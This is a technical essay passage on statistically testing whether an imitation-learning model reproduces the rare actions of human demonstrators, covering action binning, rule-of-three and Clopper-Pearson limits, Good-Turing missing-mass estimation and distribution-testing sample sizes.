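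A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average action. If half the demonstrations choose a toy on the left and half a toy on the right, it aims at the gap between them. Similarly, a simulated driver would steer into an obstacle if half the human drivers had passed it on the left and half on the right.

Another common method divides each control into bins and predicts each control separately. In the claw game, this produced combinations of horizontal and vertical position where there was no toy. Suppose that in an emergency, half of drivers brake hard and steer straight, while the other half swerve without braking. A model that predicts the two controls independently matches how often drivers brake and how often they swerve. But it does both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. The total variation distance between the model's actions and the drivers' is 0.5,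 and testing each control separately would not detect the difference.

Predicting each part of an action independently can also make real combinations too rare. If drivers brake hard and swerve in one of every 1,000 moments, and never do one without the other, a model that predicts the two independently will do both in only one of every million.

Developers can avoid impossible combinations by having the model predict each control conditional on the ones before it, or by grouping whole actions into clusters. But a cluster center taken from the full dataset may not suit the current situation. In the claw game, some centers missed the toys in a particular image.

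Pearce and colleagues favor *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a complete action. Their diffusion model reproduced the claw-game distribution much better than the other methods, but still chose a few points outside the toys. Two changes to sampling removed these points. One added refinement steps, and the other drew several actions and kept the one in the densest region. Both also reduced the variety of choices within each toy, so, like truncation in language models, they suppress some rare genuine actions along with the spurious ones.

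### What binning does to error

Binning also moves each action slightly, because the imitator can carry out only one representative value per bin. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyze how these small errors build up. They measure the reward an imitator loses compared with its demonstrator. For a demonstrator whose actions are random, they prove a bound that, leaving out constants and a confidence term, is

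lost reward ≤ H · √(log|Π| / n) + H² · ε

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and ε is the average distance between an action and its binned value. More data shrinks only the first term. Halving ε halves the second term, while a run ten times as long can make it 100 times as large. The bound holds if the effects of a small deviation fade over time and the model's action probabilities change smoothly with the situation. Cao and Xie also prove that every method in a broad class that learns from binned actions will in some cases have a loss proportional to H · ε.

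Their results favor simple bins over learned clusters, at least when the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation. A learned encoding can have a tiny average error on the recorded data but lose a fixed share of the reward once deployed, even in a stable system. Simple bins limit the error for every action, including those outside the data.

However, average reward reveals little about rare actions. Suppose a driving model divides braking from 0 to 10 m/s² into 20 equal bins, the number Pearce and colleagues used for each control, and always applies the midpoint. This rounding changes no action by more than 0.25 m/s². But the model can brake no harder than 9.75 m/s², so it gives zero probability to anything above that, however many emergency stops the data contains.

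### Checking actions after decoding

The simplest safeguard for text is to sample from the imitator, decode the output and count strings. This estimates each string's true rate under Q, regardless of how the model split it into tokens. If an action is too rare to sample, a tester can sum the probabilities of the canonical token sequence and its near neighbors, as Pohl and colleagues do, and report the total as a lower bound.

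Vieira and colleagues describe a *round-trip test* for whether canonical scoring is likely to miss much. The test decodes a sampled output, encodes it again and checks whether the tokens change. It has to work on raw bytes because common libraries hide the step between characters and bytes.

Testers should also decode strictly, so that invalid bytes raise an error, and include those failures in the count. For physical actions, they can check whether the vehicle or body can perform each combination of controls. Passing that check doesn't show that humans take the action, since a car may be able to brake and swerve at once even if no driver does.

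Passing the recorded human actions through the same encoder and decoder separates the encoding's errors from the model's. If emergency braking above 9.75 m/s² disappears from the reconstructed human data, retraining the model will not restore it. The tester should therefore compare the imitator with both the original and the reconstructed data.

The test also needs to compare human and imitator actions at the same resolution. A binned imitator repeatedly brakes at exactly 9.75 m/s², a value human drivers almost never hit exactly. Comparing exact values would therefore put the total variation distance near 1 even if the imitator drove very well. Rounding both sets of actions to the nearest 5 m/s² would remove that difference, but it would also hide the missing hard stops. The resolution should be fine enough to separate actions with different consequences, such as stopping before a pedestrian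 and stopping just after.

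## What a count of human actions shows about one rare action

The simplest check on a rare action is to count how often people take it. A tester chooses one action, or one class of actions, before looking at the human record, then counts how often it occurs in N observations. We assume for now that the observations are independent. P is the human probability of that action and Q is the imitator's, both averaged over the same contexts.

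### When the action never occurs

If people take the action with probability P, the chance of seeing it zero times in N observations is (1 − P)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of P at which a zero count would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − P)^N = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/N.

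The 95% describes how often the method works, while the probability that P lies below the limit also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and starting from that figure, with 95% confidence that the new rate was below 0.75%, lowered the limit to 0.11%. Most of the extra confidence came from the old agent's record. For an imitator, using the obvious starting guess for P, which is Q, would assume what the tester wants to check.

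The limit 3/N is also a poor estimate of P. In one screening program, Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. With 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. With a better estimate of one in 14,000, it was 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure understated her risk. A tester who substitutes 3/N for P makes a similar mistake, because the likelihood ratio Q/P is then too low and hides overestimation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the reverse problem in drug regulation, where using 3/N can make side effects that no trial patient had look more common than they are.

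### Limits for any count

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) extended this reasoning to any number of occurrences. If the action occurs k times, the upper limit is the value of P that gives a 5% chance of k or fewer occurrences. The lower limit is the value that gives a 5% chance of k or more. For a single occurrence, the lower limit solves 1 − (1 − P)^N = 0.05, which gives about 0.051/N.

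Statisticians call these limits exact because they are wrong no more often than stated. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require them for that reason. The guarantee often makes the interval between them wider than necessary.

Suppose Q is one in a million and N is one million. The table gives the limits for each count. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, so a lower and upper limit together hold with 90% confidence.

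| Human occurrences | Chance of this count if P = Q | Lower limit on P, per million | Upper limit on P, per million | Highest Q/P not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 1 | 37% | 0.051 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.36 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.82 | 7.8 | 1.2 |

### Showing that Q is too high, and showing that it isn't

Even if the imitator in this example is perfect, there is a 37% chance that the human record contains no occurrences of the action. A tester who finds none can't tell whether people take the action once in a million times or never. The upper limit on P is then three in a million, which is above Q, so the result doesn't show that the imitator overestimates the action's probability.

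A zero count can show that Q is too high only if 3/N is below Q, so N must be at least about 3/Q, which here is three million observations. If nobody ever takes the action, a record of that size is certain to show that Q is too high. If people take it a tenth as often as the imitator does, there is a 74% chance of a zero count.

Only actual occurrences of the action can provide evidence that Q is not too high. If the count is zero, P could still be zero and the ratio infinite, however large N is. One occurrence in a million observations rules out only ratios above about 20. To bring the bound below 2, the tester could collect ten million observations and require at least ten occurrences, but a perfect imitator would pass that test only 54% of the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, the tester would need about 33 million observations. Showing that a perfect imitator's Q is less than twice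 P therefore takes about eleven times as much data as showing that Q is too high for an action nobody takes.

Underestimation is much easier to detect. If Q is one in a billion and the action appears once in a million observations, the chance of that under Q is only 0.001. The tester should still check the recording before drawing a conclusion, because a single logging error would produce the same count.

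### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

A better statistical method can't get more from the same record, as a comparison of two possible human populations shows. In the first, people take actions from some set S with total probability m. In the second, they never take those actions, and their other actions keep the same relative frequencies. The imitator gives S a probability of m, so it is exactly right about the first population and wrong by an infinite factor about the second.

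A sample of N actions from the first population contains nothing from S with probability (1 − m)^N. When that happens, the sample has exactly the same distribution as one from the second population. The total variation distance between the two kinds of sample is therefore

1 − (1 − m)^N, which is at most N · m

A test's rate of detecting S in the first population can exceed its rate of wrongly reporting S in the second by at most 1 − (1 − m)^N. With m at one in a million and N at 100,000, that limit is 9.5 percentage points. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, (1 − m)^N must be at most 0.10, so N must be at least 2.3/m. Simply checking whether S occurs achieves these error rates with N at 3/m, so a cleverer method can gain little.

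The bound applies to any method that learns about P only from these N observations, including a large neural network trained on them. Knowing Q exactly doesn't help, because Q is the same in both cases. A tester can do better only with other data or an assumption that rules out one of the populations, such as the assumption that rare actions follow a pattern visible in more common ones. How much data it takes to compare whole distributions is a separate question.

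### The same problem in software reliability

Engineers faced this problem when aircraft began to depend on software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails once every ten billion hours on average, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

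Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer has no prior belief about a program's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run without failing for an equally long time. Similarly, if a million observations of human actions don't include a particular action, there is an even chance of seeing it in the next million.

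The reliability engineer's job is easier, however, because a lower failure rate is always better, and a test without failures therefore counts in the software's favor. But an imitator is supposed to match P, and a count of zero never supports a positive Q.

Some engineers hoped to avoid the long tests by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together only once in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can refute the assumption of independence where failures are common enough to observe,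 but can't confirm it where failures are too rare. A tester makes the same assumption when multiplying the separate rates of hard braking and swerving to estimate how often drivers do both at once.

In a later reply, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held, but they rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. What a tester can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt had shifted to whether the test setup and the rule for recognizing a failure could be trusted. Faster computers have helped imitator testing less, because they produce more samples from Q but no more human actions.

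*CUBICS* (2026) still calls it impractical to demonstrate self-driving cars' safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one response, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys cars in stages and uses the safe operation so far to justify the next stage. This works because a car's own driving is evidence about its failure rate. Running an imitator for longer produces no evidence about P, so a developer who deploys one in stages would also have to keep collecting human records.

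### Checking many actions

Testers usually care about more than one action. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 actions, the imitator's probability is exactly right for each, and Q times N is always 3. About 50 of those actions will not appear in the human data, and each absence will look like proof that the imitator overestimated that action's probability.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of checks, and it works even if the counts are related. If a tester checks K actions, the upper limit for a zero count becomes ln(20K)/N. This limit rises from 3/N for one action to about 9.9/N for 1,000 and 16.8/N for a million, so searching a million actions for overestimates takes about six times as much data as checking one.

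Showing that many actions are *not* overestimated is much harder. With 1,000 checks, the lower limit from a single occurrence falls from 0.051/N to about 0.00005/N. In the example where Q times N is 1, one occurrence would rule out only ratios above about 20,000.

If the tester cares about the total rate of a list of actions, it is better to count them as one class. When none of 1,000 actions occurs, the limit for the class is 3/N, while adding the separate limits gives 3,000/N. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects to combining rule-of-three limits, because their pessimism compounds.

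Choosing the action after seeing the data causes a different error. Suppose people spread a total probability of 0.01 evenly over a million unusual messages, so each has a probability of one in 100 million. In a million observations, about 9,950 of these messages appear, nearly all of them once. If the tester picks any of these and applies the usual limit, P seems to be at least 5.1 in 100 million, about five times its true value. The interval would be wrong for all 9,950 messages, although the method is supposed to fail only 5% of the time.

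One remedy is to choose actions from half of the human record and count them in the other half. Another is to choose them from the imitator's samples before looking at the human record, which suits a search for spurious actions. Either way, the tester still has to correct for the number of actions checked. Estimating the total probability of the human actions that nobody thought to name requires a different method.

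### Repeated observations of the same people

The formulas so far treat every observation as independent, but human records often contain many actions by the same person. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much dependence can matter. In its model, a program fails with probability x on each test, and a failure is followed by another with probability λ. If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the first result determines all the others, so the chance is 1 − x for any number of tests, and a million tests give no more evidence about x than one.

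People's habits can have a similar effect. Suppose a record contains 100 actions from each of 10,000 people, and none of them is the action in question. If the observations were independent, the upper limit would be three in a million. But if a few people take the action all the time and everyone else never does, the record contains only 10,000 independent observations, one per person, and the limit is three in 10,000. With only 200 users, as in OmniBehavior, a zero count for such a behavior would rule out only the possibility that more than about 1.5% of users have the habit.

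Most behavior lies between these extremes. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Survey statisticians often approximate it as

N / (1 + (c − 1) · ρ)

where c is the number of observations per person and ρ is the correlation between two observations of the same person. With 100 observations per person and a correlation of 0.1, a million observations are worth about 92,000, and the rule of three gives 33 in a million instead of three. Unfortunately, a record with no occurrences provides no way to estimate ρ for that action. The tester has to borrow a value from similar, more common behavior or assume the worst.

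When there are enough occurrences, the tester can instead resample whole people to see how much the estimate varies. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of AI agents, does this with tasks, drawing 76 at random with replacement, including all the related cases for each one, and repeating the process 5,000 times. The method is useless for a zero count, because every resample also has zero occurrences and the interval runs from zero to zero.

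Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence between tests significantly affected the conclusions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases where a series of tests with no failures should leave an assessor less confident than a series with a few. A long run of successes may be a sign that the tests are correlated and that each one adds little evidence.

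### Behavior that changes over time

People also change their behavior over time, such as when they pick up new phrases or adjust their driving to new road layouts. If P changes during the record, the count estimates its average over the period, which may differ from the rate the imitator should match now. Butler and Finelli point out that when a failure rate varies over time, testers must estimate it separately at each time of interest, which requires even more testing.

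Suppose a record contains a million observations spread evenly over ten years, and a tester trusts only the last year to reflect current behavior. N is then 100,000, and a zero count gives an upper limit of three in 100,000. Using all ten years would lower the limit to three in a million, but only if the rate has stayed the same. A handful of occurrences is far too few to check that.

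## Estimating the total probability of human actions never observed

The *missing mass* is the total human probability of all actions that do not appear in the sample. A tester can often estimate this total well, even when each action is too rare to measure individually. In the earlier example, a million unusual messages had a total probability of 0.01, and about 9,950 of them appeared in a million observations. The tester can't measure the probability of any one of the roughly 990,000 others, but can estimate their total probability to within about 0.02 percentage points.

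The method is to count *singletons*, the actions that occur exactly once, and divide by the number of observations:

missing mass ≈ (number of singletons) / N

This is the *Good-Turing estimate*. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher, and that Good later forgot Turing's simple demonstration of why it works.

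### The leave-one-out argument

A simple way to justify the estimate is to treat each observation in turn as if it came next. Suppose a tester records how ten customers respond to a refused refund. Five ask for the reason, three accept, one threatens to sue and one asks for a manager. If the tester sets aside one request for the reason, four others remain, so that action would not have been new. If the tester sets aside the threat to sue, no other threat remains, so it would have been new. The same is true of the request for a manager. Two of the ten responses would have been new, so the estimate is 20%.

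An action passes this test of novelty only if it is a singleton, which is where the formula comes from. It is exactly right on average for a sample with one fewer observation. An action with probability P(a) occurs exactly once in N observations with probability N · P(a) · (1 − P(a))^(N−1). Adding this up over all actions and dividing by N gives

average of (singletons / N) = Σ P(a) · (1 − P(a))^(N−1)

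The right-hand side is also the average missing mass after N − 1 observations, because each action a contributes P(a) when it appears in none of them. One more observation lowers this average by at most 1/N.

In the example, about 9,900 of the unusual messages occur exactly once, so the estimate is 0.99%. The true missing mass is also 0.99%.

### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Ortiz proved a guarantee in 2003 that holds for every distribution, provided the observations are independent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put it in this form. With probability at least 1 − γ,

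|missing mass − Good-Turing| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / N )

With a million observations and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0051, or about half a percentage point. That is precise enough for a missing mass of several percent, but useless for one of 1 in 10,000. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million observations.

The typical error is much smaller than this bound. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that for large samples, the mean squared error of Good-Turing is at most about 0.62/N for any distribution. With a million observations, the typical error is then at most about 0.08 percentage points. The paper also proves that every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 0.25/N for some distribution, or a typical error of 0.05 points at the same sample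 size. A better estimator could therefore reduce the worst-case typical error by little more than a third.

The error is smaller still when singletons are few. Let Φ₁ be the number of singletons and Φ₂ the number of *doubletons*, the actions that occur exactly twice. Apart from a term that matters only when singletons make up much of the sample, Rajaraman and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of

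√(Φ₁ + 2Φ₂) / N

Chang and colleagues build confidence intervals from the same quantity. When the square root is at least 2, their 95% interval extends 1.96 typical errors on either side of the estimate. Below 2, they use an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The table applies their rule to a million observations. For that many observations, the general guarantee would allow an error of about 5,070 per million in every row.

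| Singletons | Doubletons | Good-Turing, per million | Approximate 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 19,660 to 20,340 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 72 to 128 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |

The last row is close to the rule of three. These intervals are approximations without a guarantee, but they did well in simulations with uniform, geometric and power-law distributions. Chang and colleagues also tried intervals derived from guarantees like McAllester and Ortiz's. Those almost always contained the true value, but some ran from 0 to 1 even for fairly large samples.

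*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes an estimator with far less bias than Good-Turing. Lower bias helps little with a large human record, because Good-Turing's bias is at most one in a million when N is a million, and nearly all of its error comes from chance variation in the number of singletons.

### Why no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution

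Tail fidelity depends on ratios, so a tester wants to know the missing mass to within, say, 10% of its value. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can achieve an arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

The proof starts from a distribution in which each action is half as likely as the one before, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each action after the first into two variants, one with a quarter of the action's probability and the other with three quarters. The proof compares two populations that differ in how they split one of these actions, with variant A rarer in the first population and variant B rarer in the second.

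Suppose a sample contains variant A of this action and everything more common than the action, but neither variant B nor anything rarer. If the action has a total probability of u, all the rarer actions together also have probability u, because each is half as probable as the one before. The missing mass is this u plus the probability of variant B, which gives 1.75u in the first population and 1.25u in the second, a ratio of 7 to 5. Since the sample is the same, any estimator gives the same answer for both populations, which cannot be close to both values.

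Mossel and Ohannessian show that such samples occur by using a *coupling*, which draws from both populations together so that the draws agree as often as possible. At suitable sample sizes, there is at least a 2 in 10,000 chance that the two samples are identical and have the required form. An estimator must therefore fail in at least one of the two populations. They keep the one in which it fails, double the sample size and repeat the argument with the next action. This produces a single distribution for which the estimator fails at infinitely many sample sizes.

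The theorem guarantees only a relative error above 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and no attempt was made to improve these constants. It therefore shows that more data cannot always make estimates good, not that estimates are usually bad. The table shows the practical difficulty more clearly, where a sample with three singletons leaves the missing mass uncertain by a factor of 14.

Some assumptions about the tail make estimation possible again. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result of Ben-Hamou and colleagues that Good-Turing's relative error shrinks to zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit as the sample grows. Power laws meet this condition, and so do some distributions with much thinner tails that still fall off more slowly than a geometric distribution. Language is often heavy-tailed, so the assumption is reasonable for words and phrases, but it is harder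 to defend for movements of a steering wheel.

A geometric distribution does not meet the condition. But if the tester knows that the distribution is exactly geometric, they can estimate its single parameter from common actions and use it to calculate the missing mass. This method would fail on the split distributions in the proof, which look almost geometric, so the estimate is reliable only if the assumption is correct. The same impossibility applies to continuous behavior, such as the probability that the next driver brakes harder than anyone in the record.

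### Comparing the estimate with the imitator

Good-Turing estimates how much probability people give to everything outside the human record. A tester can compare it with the probability that the imitator gives to the same actions:

Q(unseen) = 1 − Σ Q(a), over every distinct action a in the human record

Both figures must average over the same contexts. If the tester cannot calculate Q(a) reliably, for instance because a string has many tokenizations, they can instead sample from the imitator and count how often the sampled action is absent from the human record. A million samples would measure a Q(unseen) of a few percent to within about 0.04 percentage points.

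The imitator should also not have been trained on the record. Training on it raises the imitator's probabilities for the recorded actions, which lowers Q(unseen) and could hide an overestimate.

Suppose a million human observations include 20,000 singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is 2%, and the imitator gives the unseen actions a total probability of 3.5%. By the general guarantee, the missing mass is at most 2.51% with 95% confidence, so the imitator gives these actions at least 0.99 percentage points too much, and the total variation distance between P and Q is at least 0.0099. The likelihood ratio for the unseen actions as a group is at least 1.39. If there are also 5,000 doubletons, the narrower interval in the table places this ratio between 1.72 and 1.78.

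Without needing a list of suspicious actions, this comparison shows that the imitator overestimates the total probability of unrecorded actions, at 3.5% compared with about 2% for people. The probabilities must sum to 100%, so the imitator also underestimates the recorded actions in total, giving them 96.5% when people take them about 98% of the time.

The tester can make a similar comparison for actions that appear in the record. Chang and colleagues give the general formula: the total probability of all actions seen exactly r times is about (r + 1) · Φ₍r+1₎ / N. For the 20,000 singletons, this is 2 × 5,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%. They make up 2% of the record, which overestimates their total probability because the tester selected them for having appeared. An imitator that gave the singletons a total probability of 2% would match the record but overestimate how often humans take these actions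 by a factor of two.

Chang and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to judge whether two X accounts have the same author. They estimate the total probability of the words that occur r times in one set of tweets, then check whether the second set uses those words at that rate. As a baseline, they split Ariana Grande's tweets into two halves, and did the same with Jimmy Fallon's. The halves matched for most values of r, but for r = 0 the second half contained more new words than estimated. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happened because some topics come up in only one tweet, or because their approximation fails for r = 0. Since the r = 0 estimate is the missing mass, a test based on it could reject an imitator even if its probabilities match human behavior.

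Dependence between observations can make the Good-Turing estimate too low. Suppose 10,000 people each contribute 100 messages, and each person uses their own unique sign-off in ten of them. Every sign-off appears ten times, so none is a singleton and they add nothing to the estimate. Yet 10% of a new person's messages would contain a sign-off that the record lacks. Leaving out one person at a time, instead of one message, corrects this. The estimate is then the share of observations whose action only one person took, which is 10% for the sign-offs and correct for new people. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of people than to the number of messages.

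Recording errors, by contrast, inflate the estimate, because a garbled transcript is usually unique and so counts as a singleton. If 0.5% of the records are garbled, each in a different way, they add half a percentage point to the estimate, and an imitator could overestimate the total probability of unseen actions by that much without failing the test.

More data lets the test cover rarer actions, and the number of doubletons (actions observed exactly twice) can be used to estimate how quickly. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each additional observation lowers the missing mass by 2Φ₂/N², where Φ₂ is the number of doubletons and N is the number of observations so far. With 5,000 doubletons, another 100,000 observations would lower the missing mass from 2% to about 1.9%. A tester can use this estimate to decide whether to collect them.

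### Which unseen actions hold the probability

If the imitator had also given 2% to the unseen actions, it would have passed. But it could have spread that 2% over the unusual things people really do, or put all of it on blank messages. Moving probability from one unseen action to another doesn't change Q(unseen), and the human record gives no evidence for one distribution over the other because it contains none of these actions.

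Better estimators of individual probabilities still don't distinguish between unseen actions. In *Besting Good-Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) estimate the probabilities of all actions together. Their method finds the spread of probabilities that best explains the counts, then uses it to adjust each action's frequency. It outperformed Good-Turing on English text and on surnames from the US census, and they prove that its accuracy is nearly the best possible by their standard. But the estimate for an action depends only on how often it occurred, so every unseen action gets the same probability, whether it is an unusual complaint or a string of random characters.

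A tester can learn more by dividing the possible actions into regions before looking at the human record. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that Good-Turing also works within a region fixed in advance. The estimate of the region's missing mass is the number of singletons inside it divided by N, with a mean squared error on the order of 1/N.

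Suppose the tester defines one region as all messages without a readable word. The human record has 30 singletons there, so the estimated human probability of unseen messages in the region is 30 in a million. If half of the imitator's 2% falls on unseen messages in this region, that is 10,000 in a million, or more than 300 times the human figure. Comparing only the totals would have missed this error, because they matched exactly. Within the region, the tester still knows only the total probability of unseen messages. Smaller regions also contain fewer singletons, so their estimates have larger relative errors.

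Choosing the region from the same record can make the estimate badly wrong. In an extreme case, the region could be everything except the record's singletons. The estimate would then be zero because the region contains no singletons, even though it contains the entire missing mass. Feldman and colleagues prove that the method remains accurate if the tester chooses from a sufficiently simple family of regions, or if the choice depends only weakly on the record. Choosing regions from the imitator's samples, as with single actions, meets the second condition.

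### Singletons and the errors of calibrated models

Kalai and colleagues link singletons to a model's errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training data contains no false answers. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. This rate estimates, by the Good-Turing argument, how often a new example will concern a fact missing from the training data.

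The model has no way to know these missing facts. If it is *calibrated*, it still gives unlikely-looking answers as much total probability as the training distribution does, and most of that falls on wrong answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should therefore give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

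error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to its own high-probability answers and the probability the training distribution gives to those answers.

After the correction for sample size, a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 7.7% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million examples, and at least about 19% for one trained on a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly tight for large training sets.

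An imitator can therefore pass the comparison of totals and still produce many spurious actions. The theorem doesn't predict well how many, because most behavior follows patterns. A model trained on thousands of threats to sue can write a plausible new one, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday. The theorem also applies most directly to base models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. A poorly calibrated model can have a lower error rate than the singleton rate suggests. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it imitates people very poorly.

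### What counts as the same action

All of these figures depend on when two actions count as the same. In a sample of 1,000 customer messages, perhaps 950 are unique as exact strings, which gives a Good-Turing estimate of 95%. If the same messages are sorted into 30 kinds of request, perhaps three kinds occur only once, and the estimate is 0.3%. Splitting a category never lowers the missing mass, because if a category is unseen, so is everything in it. As the categories become finer, nearly every observation becomes a singleton and the estimate approaches one. For braking force measured to many decimal places, the estimate is already one because no value repeats.

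The comparison with Q is then useless. If people have a 99.9% chance of producing a string that is not in the record, a good imitator and a terrible one can both have that same chance.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much the choice of categories affects whether data appears to cover the situations a system will encounter in use. They measure the total probability of all situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples. They first sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 categories, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of probability in categories with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

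They divided a second set of motion data into still finer categories and estimated that 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions and took the match as evidence of a general pattern. I give the match little weight because they chose how finely to divide the motion data. They present the measure as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated these results from plain frequencies, as the share of observations in categories seen one to four times. The Good-Turing estimate would also include categories seen exactly five times, so it would be at least as high.

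The categories must be coarse enough that the missing mass is well below one but, like the bins for braking, fine enough to separate actions with different consequences. No single level of detail is likely to do both for conversation. The tester can therefore fix several levels in advance, such as the kind of request, the request together with its tone, and the exact wording of short messages. The tester then compares the Good-Turing estimate with Q(unseen) at each level, dividing the permitted 5% error among the comparisons.

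If the tester puts every unclassifiable message under "other", a single odd human message makes the whole category count as seen. The imitator could then produce any amount of nonsense without adding to Q(unseen). Treating each unclassifiable message as its own category avoids this. The program or person sorting the messages must also apply the same rules to both sources, because a sorter that assigns every strange message to the nearest familiar request will make spurious actions look ordinary.

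## How many samples it takes to compare two whole distributions

A tester can also compare P and Q over all possible actions, without choosing an action or region to examine. Let k be the number of possible actions and N the number of human observations, which we again assume are independent. In *identity testing*, the tester knows Q exactly and has samples from P. In *closeness testing*, the tester has only samples from each, which makes it a two-sample test. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) sets the same standard for both. The test must, with a probability of at least two thirds, say, accept if P equals Q and reject if the distance between them is at least ε. If the distance is between zero and ε, either answer is acceptable.

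The problem is identity testing if the tester can compute the imitator's probabilities, and closeness testing if the tester can only collect the imitator's replies. In the second case, the tester can still collect as many replies as computer time allows.

### Counting collisions

Many of these tests rely on *collisions*, which are pairs of observations of the same action. Suppose there are 10,000 possible actions and the imitator takes each equally often. If people do the same, two observations match with probability 1 in 10,000, so the 124,750 pairs among 500 observations of people contain about 12.5 collisions on average. If people use only half the actions, each equally often, the average is about 25. A tester can usually tell these cases apart with 500 observations, although at least 9,500 actions never appear in the sample.

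Detecting smaller differences takes more data. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that a uniform distribution has the lowest possible collision probability, 1/k. A distribution at total variation distance ε from uniform has a collision probability of at least (1 + ε²)/k. With N observations, a uniform P produces about N²/2k collisions, and that number varies by chance by about its square root, N/√(2k). The excess to detect is ε² · N²/2k, which exceeds the chance variation once N is above √(2k)/ε². The paper proves that 3,200 · √k/ε² observations are enough for the test to give the right answer at least three times in four. When P is uniform, 6 · √k/ε² is enough, so the constant 3,200 is probably higher than necessary.

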